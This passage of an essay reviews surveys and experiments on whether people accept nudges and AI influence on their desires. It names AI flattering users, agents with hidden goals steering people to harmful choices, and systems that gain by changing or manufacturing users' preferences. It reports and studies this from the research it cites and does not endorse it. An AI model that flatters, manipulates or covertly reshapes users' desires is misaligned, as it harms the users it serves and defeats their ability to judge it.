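The Gothenburg team takes the second possibility seriously. It says people may have an "autonomy bias", a tendency to see themselves as the source of their actions unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. The team first replies that if people are to judge for themselves, their judgment that they are fine settles the matter. But by that reasoning, it would also settle the matter for someone whom a nudge had completely deceived. The team also replies that participants who understood the disclosure knew enough for their answers to count. This is more persuasive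 for the imaginary flat, where the default still had a large effect on those participants, than for the donation, where it had no clear effect on them.

Part of the gap may instead arise because the surveys and experiments ask different questions. Survey respondents usually judge whether a policy is acceptable for everyone, while participants in these experiments judge a choice they have just made. Someone can feel in full control of her donation and still oppose charities ticking the box in advance. Participants may also hesitate to criticise the researchers who pay them, though this pressure is much milder than the one that may conceal disapproval in China.

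For small and fairly visible nudges, the evidence suggests that surveys exaggerate the loss of autonomy, since people expected to lose a little and, on average, did not feel that they had. This conclusion is less convincing for defaults that settle an important decision when people do nothing. The Dutch ratings suggest that a minority may feel a loss of autonomy from such defaults, and the British experiment shows that people who object to nudging in principle can remain resentful.

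Telling people about a nudge is not enough to decide between the explanations. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested defaults in hypothetical advance directives, which state what medical treatment a person would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told participants about the defaults either before or after they completed the form, then let them revise it. The defaults still influenced the answers. Participants may have been happy with their choices, or they may have thought the defaults hadn't influenced them. Learning that a default influences people in general doesn't tell a person whether it influenced her, and most people expect nudges to affect others more than themselves.

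A better test would show people how the nudge had affected their choice. Researchers could ask participants what they want, set a default for a random half when they choose some weeks later, and then show all of them whether their decisions differed from their earlier answers. Participants would then choose again with no default. If those whose decisions had changed mostly kept the new choice and did not mind the default, that would suggest people object to nudges less than surveys indicate. If they felt autonomous until they saw the comparison, and then objected or switched back more often than people who had never faced the default, that would be evidence that they had lost some autonomy without noticing.

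Researchers could test whether objections to nudging fade with experience by repeating the British experiment, this time leaving alone a random half of the people who refuse and nudging the other half anyway. The objections would have faded if the nudged people became no more resentful than those left alone, and disliked nudging less after several months of it. Lasting resentment among people who knew about the nudge would count against fading, even if their choices never changed.

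## What surveys find about influence by AI systems

The cafeteria manager has to arrange the food the same way for everyone. If she replaced the counter with an ordering app that had an AI assistant, the assistant could treat each customer differently. It could learn, for instance, that Clara buys chocolate after long meetings. It could tailor what it says to her, perhaps by mentioning the soup first on days when she usually skips lunch. It could also try to change her, by talking her out of the chocolate or by altering her tastes until she no longer wanted it.

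Clara might welcome an assistant that remembers her orders but resent one that tries to change her tastes. Surveying people only on whether they like "personalised AI" would not reveal this difference.

### Which information a system may use

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's attitudes to six ways of personalising an AI model's answers. In September 2025, the researchers invited back 530 people from an earlier study of what people want from chatbots. Participants talked with four models, then used sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to show how much they agreed that each method would make the AI more useful to them, that it "still lets me keep control and preserve my autonomy", and that they would feel comfortable with it.

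These averages follow from the published regression results:

| What the model uses | Useful | In control | Comfortable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the person wrote | 77 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| The person's ratings of its answers | 74 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| All previous conversations | 71 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Demographics, such as age and education | 64 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Psychological traits, such as mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
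| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 41 | 34 | 32 | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately tells the model what she likes, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Passive methods scored 26 points lower on comfort, 22 lower on control and 17 lower on usefulness, so people expected less help from them as well as less control. The exception was chat history, which participants thought almost as useful as ratings but scored 11 points lower on control.

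A wish for control probably explains only part of the gap between active and passive methods. The passive methods differ from one another by up to 28 points, and pointing a camera at someone's face is more intrusive than recording her age. Without the camera, the gap shrinks from 22 to 16 points. A better test would collect the same information both ways, with users reporting their mood in one version and the system inferring it in the other.

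Familiarity may also have helped the active methods. Participants had just spent most of an hour judging answers, and they had written instructions for an AI model in the earlier study.

The participants were born in 52 countries, but 42 percent came from the United Kingdom or the United States. Sizeable groups came from South Africa, Chile and Mexico. Only 14 people were born in Asia, one of them in China, which is too few to show whether the very high approval of nudges in China and South Korea extends to AI.

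### Whether people want tailored answers

All six methods involve tailoring, so the ratings show which information people would let a model use, rather than whether they want tailored answers at all. Other results from PRISM-X are better evidence of that. In 2023, 42 percent of the participants wrote that they wanted personalised guidance from AI. When they could revise their statements two years later, the share rose to 50 percent. No other type of preference became significantly more common.

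Participants also rated the four models without knowing which ones were personalised. The first was an ordinary model. Kirk and colleagues had trained the second on ratings from everyone in the earlier study, and the third to also take account of each participant's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

The individually trained model scored 5.8 points higher than the ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 1.5 points higher than the model trained on everyone's ratings. The model with the written description scored 3.6 points lower than the ordinary one, largely because its answers were shorter. Tailoring to the individual therefore added little, though many participants said they wanted it.

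Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree) and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.3 points higher, with answer length and the other measured traits held constant.

This complicates the high score for learning from ratings. A user controls her ratings but may not foresee what the model will learn from them. She could keep rewarding flattering answers and still not want an assistant that flatters her, in which case her ratings would conflict with her higher-order desire.

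People may also react differently when they can see that a recommendation is tailored to them. In the simulated online shop described in *Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?* (2026), shoppers felt less in control when an AI recommendation referred to their own preferences and past behaviour.

### A bank that wanted to use payment records

A Dutch dispute shows that people can object when a company finds a new use for information it already has. In June 2019, the bank ING changed its privacy statement so that it could use customers' payment records to advertise its own products. For example, it could tell people who received child benefit about bank accounts for children (DutchNews.nl, *Booked a flight and paid via ING?*, 2019).

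In July the Dutch data protection authority warned all Dutch banks about using payment data for marketing. Bird & Bird's *Dutch Data Protection Authority warns banks to refrain from using transactional data* reports that consumers complained and politicians asked questions in parliament. The authority said it had received a "significant amount of complaints", according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA*. Katja Mur, a member of its board, said payment details give a complete picture of people's lives, including the associations they belong to, as DutchNews.nl's *Look away* (2019) reported.

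Customers complained about how ING planned to use their payment records, not about the bank having them, since it needed them to run their accounts. A mother may be glad to receive her child benefit and still dislike an advertisement based on it. She may also suspect that the offer serves the bank more than her family. People who suspect a financial motive behind a nudge also tend to approve of it less.

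An earlier ING plan drew criticism even though the first customers would have been volunteers. The bank wanted to let other companies make offers based on customers' spending, so that a garden centre, for example, could reach people who bought plants every March. It hoped to try this with a couple of thousand customers willing to share their data, according to Finextra's *ING retreats from plan for targeted ads based on spending history*. A consumer organisation objected, and ING dropped the plan. Privacy-Web's *Kan financial microtargeting gebaseerd worden op een gerechtvaardigd belang* (2019) dates the plan to 2014.

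Complaints come from the people who mind most, so they don't show how many customers objected. The 2019 reports also describe the bank's plans and don't establish that any parent received such an offer.

### Persuasion by people and by chatbots

Unlike ING, which wanted to sell products, a political campaign may want to change what people believe. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested whether people object to the attempt to persuade, to the use of AI, or to both. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each respondent named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side.

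The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four versions, in which either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot tried either to inform or to persuade. In the informing versions, the campaigner or chatbot answered questions, shared information and left the respondent to decide what to do with it. In the persuading versions, the campaigner or chatbot used persuasion techniques to try to change the respondent's opinion and adapted its arguments to what the respondent said.

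Respondents rated three statements about acceptability, including whether the approach felt manipulative, and three about threats to their freedom. The published coefficients imply these averages on scales from 1 to 7:

| Version | Acceptability, US | Acceptability, UK | Threat to freedom, US | Threat to freedom, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who informs | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Chatbot that informs | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
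| Human who persuades | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Chatbot that persuades | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

On average, people rated attempts to persuade as less acceptable than simply giving information, by 0.50 points in the United States and 0.57 in the United Kingdom. They also rated chatbots as less acceptable than people, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They therefore found a chatbot that only gave information about as acceptable as a person trying to change their minds.

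People seem to object to persuasion and to the chatbot for different reasons. Persuasion raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, while the chatbot raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. But when respondents judged whether campaigns should operate this way at all, the chatbot lowered their ratings more than persuasion did. Many people apparently feel pressured by persuasion, and think a machine shouldn't deliver the message even when it doesn't pressure them.

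Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to mind persuasion more when it came from a chatbot. They found no sign of this in either country, and some British results suggested the opposite. Britons expected a chatbot's impact to be 0.51 points less positive than a human's when both were informing people. The gap was only 0.12 points when both were trying to persuade, and could be due to chance. Perhaps people who already dislike the persuasion have less reason to rate it lower because it comes from a chatbot.

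Disapproval also did not always match what people said they would do. Respondents were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. But they had less trust in organisations that used chatbots, and said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns if the practice became common. These reactions were strongest among people who considered AI risky.

The lower approval of persuasion may partly reflect a dislike of tailoring, because only the persuading versions mentioned adapting arguments to the respondent. The informing versions also reminded people that the decision was theirs. A fairer comparison would add a campaigner who persuades everyone with the same arguments and one who tailors information without trying to persuade.

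The situation is also unfavourable to the persuader, because respondents rated the importance of their issue above 6 out of 7 and the campaign always opposed their view. Their answers are better evidence about unwelcome persuasion than about an assistant that someone has asked for help with their diet.

### Help that people choose for themselves

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, including several that are closer to that kind of help. Each person judged 12 of them, chosen at random. For each use, respondents ticked the qualities that applied, such as being risky or benefiting someone, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

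| Use of AI | Acceptability | See a benefit (%) | See a risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing your personality and suggesting ways to improve yourself | 4.99 | 64 | 33 |
| Choosing all your news, entertainment and social media | 4.86 | 56 | 35 |
| Emotional support in personal crises | 4.25 | 62 | 37 |
| Deciding your development goals and learning priorities | 4.22 | 52 | 48 |
| Tracking all your actions to give better personalised help | 4.00 | 56 | 61 |
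| Choosing your career path and major life decisions | 3.29 | 26 | 74 |
| Acting as your main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 35 | 81 |
| Deciding who you should vote for | 2.11 | 20 | 67 |

About 70 people judged each use, so small differences between scores mean little. But people were clearly more comfortable with an AI that suggests improvements than with one that makes their major decisions. The use in the second row is the closest to a recommender system, the software that selects what people see on a video or social media site. It scored well above the midpoint of 4.

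People also found suggestions for self-improvement more acceptable than having an AI track everything they do. These answers don't rank changing a person as always more serious than learning about her, since a great deal of surveillance can bother people more than a little advice. The wording also matters, because the survey items describe someone using or relying on an AI, which suggests that she chose to.

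In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 97 people to judge five health uses of AI, including a customised lifestyle coach that gives personal advice on healthy living. The researchers scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1. When people were asked whether each use should be developed, the least popular, medical advice, averaged 0.34, which means that (1 + 0.34) / 2, or 67 percent, said yes. More than two thirds must therefore have supported developing the lifestyle coach.

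Respondents were less sure of their answers about the coach than about any other health use. One thought it might improve some people's health, but would switch to opposing it if it harmed even one person. Across the five uses, respondents supported development in 84 percent of answers and said they would use the service themselves in about 75 percent. As with nudges, some people approve of help for others that they don't want themselves.

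Whether the user asked for the help may matter a lot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what all 1,500 participants in the original PRISM study wrote about how AI should behave. People often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49 percent. Fewer than a quarter raised any other single value, including the category that covered AI bias and influence on users. Most people evidently did not think of influence unprompted, but they wrote only about 40 words each and might have objected to it if asked.

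### Whether the same factors matter as with nudges

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether five qualities could predict how acceptable people found each use. For the 40 personal uses, their regression gives this formula:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

For each quality, the formula uses the share of respondents who ticked it, from 0 to 1. It predicts 4.63 for an AI that suggests ways to improve yourself and 4.11 for one that decides your development goals. More people saw a benefit in the suggestions (64 percent compared with 52 percent). That difference accounts for 2.72 × 0.12 = 0.33 points of the predicted gap, more than the difference in any other quality.

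The importance respondents gave to benefit is similar to the finding that people approve of nudges they expect to work. But the option they ticked was "creates benefit to someone", which could mean a company. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether people care more about AI that serves their own goals, as Gold and colleagues' results suggest they do with nudges.

People found both personal and organisational uses less acceptable when they involved dishonesty, much as they approved less of the cinema messages when these were hidden. Reduced accountability had a clear effect only for organisational uses.

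Unnaturalness has no obvious counterpart in the nudge surveys. It may be related to the objection to political chatbots, where people seemed to mind a machine taking a role they associate with humans. The formula may leave out something people care about, because none of its five qualities measures a threat to autonomy. Respondents in Jung and Mellers' survey saw such a threat in defaults, and the political experiment found one in persuasion.

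Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91 percent of the variation in average acceptability. Part of this may be because people who dislike a use are quicker to call it risky or dishonest, a problem that also affects perceived effectiveness. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 47 percent of the variation, so they still help explain acceptability, though less well than the first figure suggests.

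People with experience of a particular use also tended to find it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses. This may be because objections fade with experience, as some of the nudge experiments suggest, but people who object to a use are less likely to try it.

### The missing question about desires

None of these studies addresses whether an AI system may change what its users want. PRISM-X covers how a model adapts to its user, but not how the user might change in response. The political experiment is about opinions, and someone can change her mind about a tax while wanting the same things as before.

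The survey items closest to influence on desires are the AI that suggests ways to improve yourself and the AI that decides your development goals. Neither has to change what a person wants. Clara could accept a suggestion to keep chocolate out of her desk and still crave it as much as before. She could also let an assistant set her the goal of learning Spanish and never come to care about the language.

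A survey question about desire change would need to specify what the person wants to want and whether she asked for help. Clara might ask the cafeteria's assistant to help her stop craving chocolate. Gretchen, who is happy with her high-calorie lunches, might find after a year of the assistant's suggestions that she prefers salad, though she never asked to change. An item about "AI that helps people eat better" would cover both women, so a respondent who approved of the first case and objected to the second could not say so.

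## How far the findings carry over to AI that changes desires

Anyone who wants to know what the public would accept from an AI system that changes desires has to reason from answers about other things, mostly nudges. The reasoning might go like this:

1. People approve of influence that serves their own goals.
2. They prefer influence they can think about.
3. AI influence on desires resembles a nudge in the ways that matter.
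4. Therefore AI systems should influence desires only in ways that serve people's own goals and that people can think about.

Surveys support the first two steps, with exceptions. Many people approve of a nudge because they like its aim rather than because they want help, and the preference for deliberative nudges is sometimes tiny. The third step is an analogy that no survey has tested. The fourth moves from what people approve of to what AI systems should do, which needs a separate argument.

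### Public nudges and private assistants

All 15 policies in the questionnaire that Sunstein and colleagues used are public measures that treat everyone alike, and most concern a single kind of choice, such as what to order in a chain restaurant. Citizens can read the law behind such a nudge, journalists can photograph a checkout, and voters can replace the government.

When someone talks privately with an assistant on their phone, no other customer sees the same arrangement and could complain about it. Reisch (2020), in *Nudging hell und dunkel* ("nudging, light and dark"), also points out that people recognise influence less easily in a user interface than in a shop display. She adds that people do not yet expect highly effective manipulation online and are less alert there than in shops, where they have experience.

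An assistant can treat each user differently, so its influence could fit a user's goals better than a public nudge does. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, a 2025 article in *Mind & Society*, argues that AI could help identify what individuals want and match nudging techniques to the people who respond to them. But an assistant that knows which techniques work on a user can also choose the one she is least likely to resist. Reisch reports the argument that messages tailored to a person's values, purchases and current mood undermine her freedom to choose if she doesn't know about the tailoring.

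Time makes a further difference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse mathematically what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later helping at +100. After n steps his scores add up to

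−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore does best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues warn that short-sighted systems can cause other harms, such as serving clickbait.

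The third step of the argument is therefore sound for only some assistants. An assistant that displays a shopper's budget does much the same thing as a label. An assistant that works on her desires for months no longer fits the definition of a nudge well, because a nudge must be easy to avoid. When a shop puts sweets round the corner, a customer who wants them can still walk there. If an assistant has removed her desire for sweets, she can still get them just as easily but has no reason to.

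### Four assistants for a late-night shopper

Suppose Ruth buys clothes on her phone most nights after eleven. She enjoys it at the time, but she later regrets most of the purchases and wishes she didn't have the craving. Her AI assistant could respond in four ways.

| | Gives reasons openly | Works silently |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth asked for help** | Shows her what she spent last month and asks whether the coat can wait until morning | Shows her duller photographs and plainer clothes, so that shopping slowly loses its appeal |
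| **Ruth did not ask** | Tells her it has noticed the habit, explains why she might be happier without it, and returns to the subject over several weeks | Dulls the photographs without her request or knowledge |

The closest match in the surveys is the shopping vignette by Felsen and colleagues, in which respondents compared two credit cards, one with a programme to encourage prudent purchases.

**Asked, with reasons.** In the deliberative version, the card displayed the shopper's balance and budget, and people who wanted help with such purchases liked it more. In an Australian survey of financial nudges, feedback on a monthly budget received one of the higher ratings. So there is good evidence that people like Ruth would approve of this assistant's method, but extending that approval to the effect on her wants is extrapolation. The respondents judged a display that might stop a purchase.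 They were not asked whether they would mind if, after a few months of such reminders, coats no longer interested them.

**Requested but unnoticed influence.** Felsen and colleagues discuss a case like this. Lowering someone's hunger without her noticing would weaken a lower-order desire and so help her act on a higher-order desire not to overeat. The case was theoretical, and no respondent judged it. In the shopping vignette, people who wanted help also liked the subconscious programme more than others did, but wanting help did little to change the general preference for the conscious one. Ruth's request would therefore probably make the unnoticed method more acceptable, but still less acceptable than the open one.

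But these respondents had read how the programme worked before they chose a card. Their answers are relevant to an assistant that tells Ruth at the start, "I can make the shop look duller, and I won't remind you each time." We can infer little from the surveys about what she would think if she asked only for help and the assistant never mentioned its method.

Ruth didn't ask the assistant to influence her, but it does so openly. People don't ask for labels and information campaigns either, and these are the most popular nudges. But they address everybody, while this assistant has studied Ruth's purchases, and people are warier of AI models that draw on their past conversations or psychological traits than of models that follow their written instructions. Respondents also gave low ratings to political chatbots that tried to persuade them, although those chatbots argued against the respondents'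 own views. The surveys support offering Ruth information, but we can only guess whether people would accept an assistant that campaigns for weeks against one of their pleasures.

If the assistant changes Ruth's desires without being asked and without telling her, the nearest comparison is subliminal advertising against smoking and overeating, which majorities rejected in most of the surveyed countries but accepted in several. Those figures are a poor guide to this assistant, because respondents were judging a law that they could read about and that served familiar health aims, not a private company secretly altering a customer's tastes. The company might also prefer to strengthen Ruth's craving. People tend to disapprove of a nudge when they suspect a financial motive, but Ruth can only suspect one if she notices the influence.

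### Influence that people do not notice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether people notice. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed the decision with an AI agent that tried to help them. Others talked with an agent that secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and some of these agents also had a list of psychological tactics to use.

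In the purchasing decisions, about 60 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative agent. For the helpful agent, the paper's results section gives 28 percent and its abstract gives 36 percent. In the emotional decisions, the share was about 42 percent with the manipulative agent and 13 percent with the helpful one. The tactics made little difference.

Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful, between 76 and 87 percent depending on the agent and the type of decision, compared with 87 to 98 percent for the helpful agent. In the purchasing decisions, 13 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive after talking to the manipulative agent without tactics, and 29 percent did after talking to the one with tactics. In the emotional decisions, no more than 10 percent did. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly,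 so more people may have had suspicions. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a different choice after one conversation doesn't show a lasting change in what someone wants. But if a company had asked these participants only whether the assistant was helpful, most would have said yes even when it had harmed them.

Looking for manipulative language is not a reliable safeguard either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India discussed policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards instead. The model always had a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its responses contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers instructed it to use them, compared with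 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Both versions changed more people's beliefs about policy than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. Some of these changes probably came from ordinary persuasion, since the researchers counted every change of belief in the intended direction.

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

If people often miss the influence, one might ask them afterward whether they are happy with the result. This seems to fit Thaler and Sunstein's test of whether people are "better off, as judged by themselves". But Sunstein asks whether the judgment that counts is the one people make before or after the nudge.

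Sunstein thinks that when people recognise that they have a self-control problem, it makes no difference whether they judge a nudge before or after it happens. His example is Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and quits after seeing graphic warnings. Ted would have welcomed the warnings beforehand and welcomes them now. Ruth resembles Ted if she asked for help. Sunstein disputes Sugden's view that such people are uncommon, reporting that 70 percent of about 200 people in an online poll agreed that they had a self-control problem. The question began by telling them that many people have one, which may have encouraged agreement, and admitting to a weakness is very different from asking someone to change one's tastes.

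Approval is uninformative when the influence creates the preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Asking Mary therefore cannot settle which plan the employer should have chosen. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach the same conclusion about life-changing experiences, where people may be happy with their choice either way.

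Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case in which judging a nudge by later approval seems to give the wrong answer. A man prefers to stay childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, his values change, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes this test, although the government steered him towards a goal he did not have and knew that doing so would change his goals.

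An obvious fix is to require that people approve both before and after their desires change. Four cases show what each rule would allow. The case of Jonathan comes from Sunstein, and Carroll and colleagues adapted the case of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

| Case | Approves beforehand | Approves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks an assistant to weaken her craving, and it does | Yes | Yes |
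| Jonathan likes phoning while he drives, until vivid warnings put him off it for good | No | Yes |
| A shop's assistant makes Ruth enjoy late-night buying more, and her regrets fade | No | Yes |
| Derek longs to be a poet, his assistant spurs him on, and he dislikes the life | Yes | No |

The shop's assistant would be acceptable if people only had to approve of the change afterwards. Requiring approval beforehand would rule it out, but would also rule out Jonathan's warnings and allow Derek's unhappy career. Requiring prior approval can also keep people from revising their present views. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's values at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

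A rule that requires approval both before and after the change allows only the first case. It is the safest of the three rules, but it excludes changes like Jonathan's, which people are glad of afterward though they would not have requested them. No rule about when people must approve can separate Jonathan from the customer of the shop's assistant, because both give the same answers. They differ in how the change came about and whom it benefited. Jonathan learned of a real danger, while the shop encouraged a habit in its customer that made the shop money.

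Asking people both before and after an influence also requires knowing when it began, which is easy for a single nudge. But if an assistant has been at work since January and asks Ruth in March whether she would like to enjoy shopping more, it may already have influenced her answer. Someone has to ask her before the assistant starts and keep a record of what she says. Pettigrew thinks that even the combined test is inadequate, and he develops an alternative from his own theory of how to choose when one's values will change.

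The wording of the question matters too. Pettigrew notes that a person may be glad of her choice but not of having been nudged into it, because she wants to be the author of her own life, mistakes included. Similarly, the British participants who had refused to be nudged resented the nudge more than the others did, even though nearly all of them kept their donations. Ruth should therefore be asked separately whether she is glad to shop less and whether she is glad that the assistant changed what she wants.

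Carroll and colleagues consider a much stricter standard that avoids choosing a date. It allows a system to act only if

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(no system) for every θ

θ is any state of mind the system could produce in the person, and EU_θ is the expected value of everything that happens, judged from that state of mind. All the people Ruth could become must agree that she is no worse off with the assistant than without it. One of them is a Ruth who loves shopping at midnight and would regard the dull photographs as a loss. She would have a veto, even though the actual Ruth asked for help. In several of their examples, only doing nothing meets this standard.

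Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits influence people would not want or forbids too much. The choice of standard matters in practice because developers train AI systems to score well on one. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction, and she asks it to help her eat healthily. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, leaving her content with fast food. Her later approval would then be worse than weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because the assistant was trained to produce it.

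### Six principles for nudging

In their 2019 book *Trusting Nudges*, Sunstein and Reisch drew six principles from the survey answers and proposed them as a bill of rights for nudging. Ball, Pykett and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Challenges and Frameworks for Behavioural Public Policies*, summarise them:

1. Officials must pursue legitimate ends.
2. Nudges must respect individual rights.
3. Nudges must fit people's values and interests.
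4. Nudges must not manipulate.
5. Nudges should not take things from people and give them to others without explicit consent.
6. Nudges should be transparent.

Reisch holds that these rules apply in the digital world as well as the physical one. But they were written for governments, and some of them are much weaker when an assistant can change what its user wants.

The demand for legitimate ends needs a different basis when it is applied to AI assistants. Sunstein and Reisch do not try to settle which ends are legitimate. For governments, Reisch relies on parliamentary control to limit nudging, and she treats commercial nudges as marketing, outside the kind of policy she defends. A company's assistant is not under parliamentary control, so the nearest substitute is a goal the user has set herself, such as Ruth's wish to stop buying clothes at midnight.

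The requirement to respect people's rights applies to AI with little change. Sunstein and Reisch give the example of a ballot designed to favour the incumbent, which is unacceptable even though voters can still choose any candidate. By the same reasoning, a company could not excuse everything its AI assistant does by pointing out that users can switch it off.

The principle about values and interests carries over least well. An assistant that changes Ruth's values can make almost any outcome fit them, so the principle is only useful if it refers to the values she had before the influence began. Yet Sunstein and Reisch would not hold officials to people's existing values in every case. They would let a government nudge people away from ethnic or religious discrimination, and they call the question of when officials may do this delicate. The question is even more delicate for a private company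 that acts on one person at a time.

Sunstein and Reisch admit that manipulation is hard to define, and describe the rule against it as a presumption in most of the countries they studied. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Silently dulling Ruth's photographs would meet that definition if she had not agreed to it. If she had agreed in advance, the case would be less clear, because she would have used her reason to choose the method.

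Researchers inferred the rule against taking things without consent from people's objections to automatic donations of money and organs. They advise caution in applying it, because taxes and military service take a great deal without individual consent and nobody knows where the rule stops applying. The rule gives Ruth surprisingly little protection. If the shop's assistant increases her craving, she will explicitly consent to every payment by clicking "buy", even though the assistant produced her wish to buy.

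Transparency is as desirable for an assistant as for a government, but Sunstein and Reisch's principle has an exception that becomes dangerous when applied to an assistant. They accept that officials may have to keep a nudge hidden while they test it, as long as they publish and justify the results afterwards. A government's trial ends, but an assistant that adapts to its user is always testing what works on her, so the exception could cover everything it does. A workable version would follow what Reisch explains in Copenhagen Business School's *Researchers: We need a Bill of Rights for nudging*, that people should know when someone is nudging them and who it is. They would also need to know which of their desires the assistant is trying to change.

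### Approval and permissibility

Even if all six principles carried over, they would not show that an approved form of influence is right. Sunstein and colleagues write that a nudge might be very popular and still do little good and considerable harm, or raise serious ethical problems on reflection. In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein (2026) argues that whether a nudge is ethical depends largely on whether it promotes or undermines welfare, autonomy and dignity. He also argues that concern for welfare makes many nudges a duty, which implies that even an unpopular nudge could be obligatory.

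Ball and colleagues suspect that the distinction between public acceptability and legitimacy gets lost in practice. They ask whether policymakers treat acceptability as a test of legitimacy, and they cite Sunstein and Reisch's surveys as an example of acceptability being used as a justification. Sunstein and Reisch's own caveats count against that criticism, but deriving a bill of rights from survey answers does make acceptability and legitimacy easy to confuse.

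In its last step, the argument about AI moves from what people approve of to what is morally right. Even if people approve of open influence that serves their goals, it does not follow that AI systems should influence desires only in that way. That conclusion needs a moral premise, for example that it wrongs a person to change her desires without her understanding, even if she ends up content. Surveys can measure how many people would accept that premise, but they cannot establish that it is true. The common dislike of hidden influence suggests that many would accept it.

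Majority approval also matters less for an AI assistant than for public policy. A cafeteria manager has to choose one layout for everyone, and so has to go by what most customers accept, but an assistant can ask each user. Even if 80 percent of people welcomed help with late-night shopping, an assistant would not be entitled to change the desires of someone in the other 20 percent. And if only 20 percent welcomed it, the assistant could still help a user who wanted it. Surveys are more useful for deciding what an assistant should do before its user has said anything.
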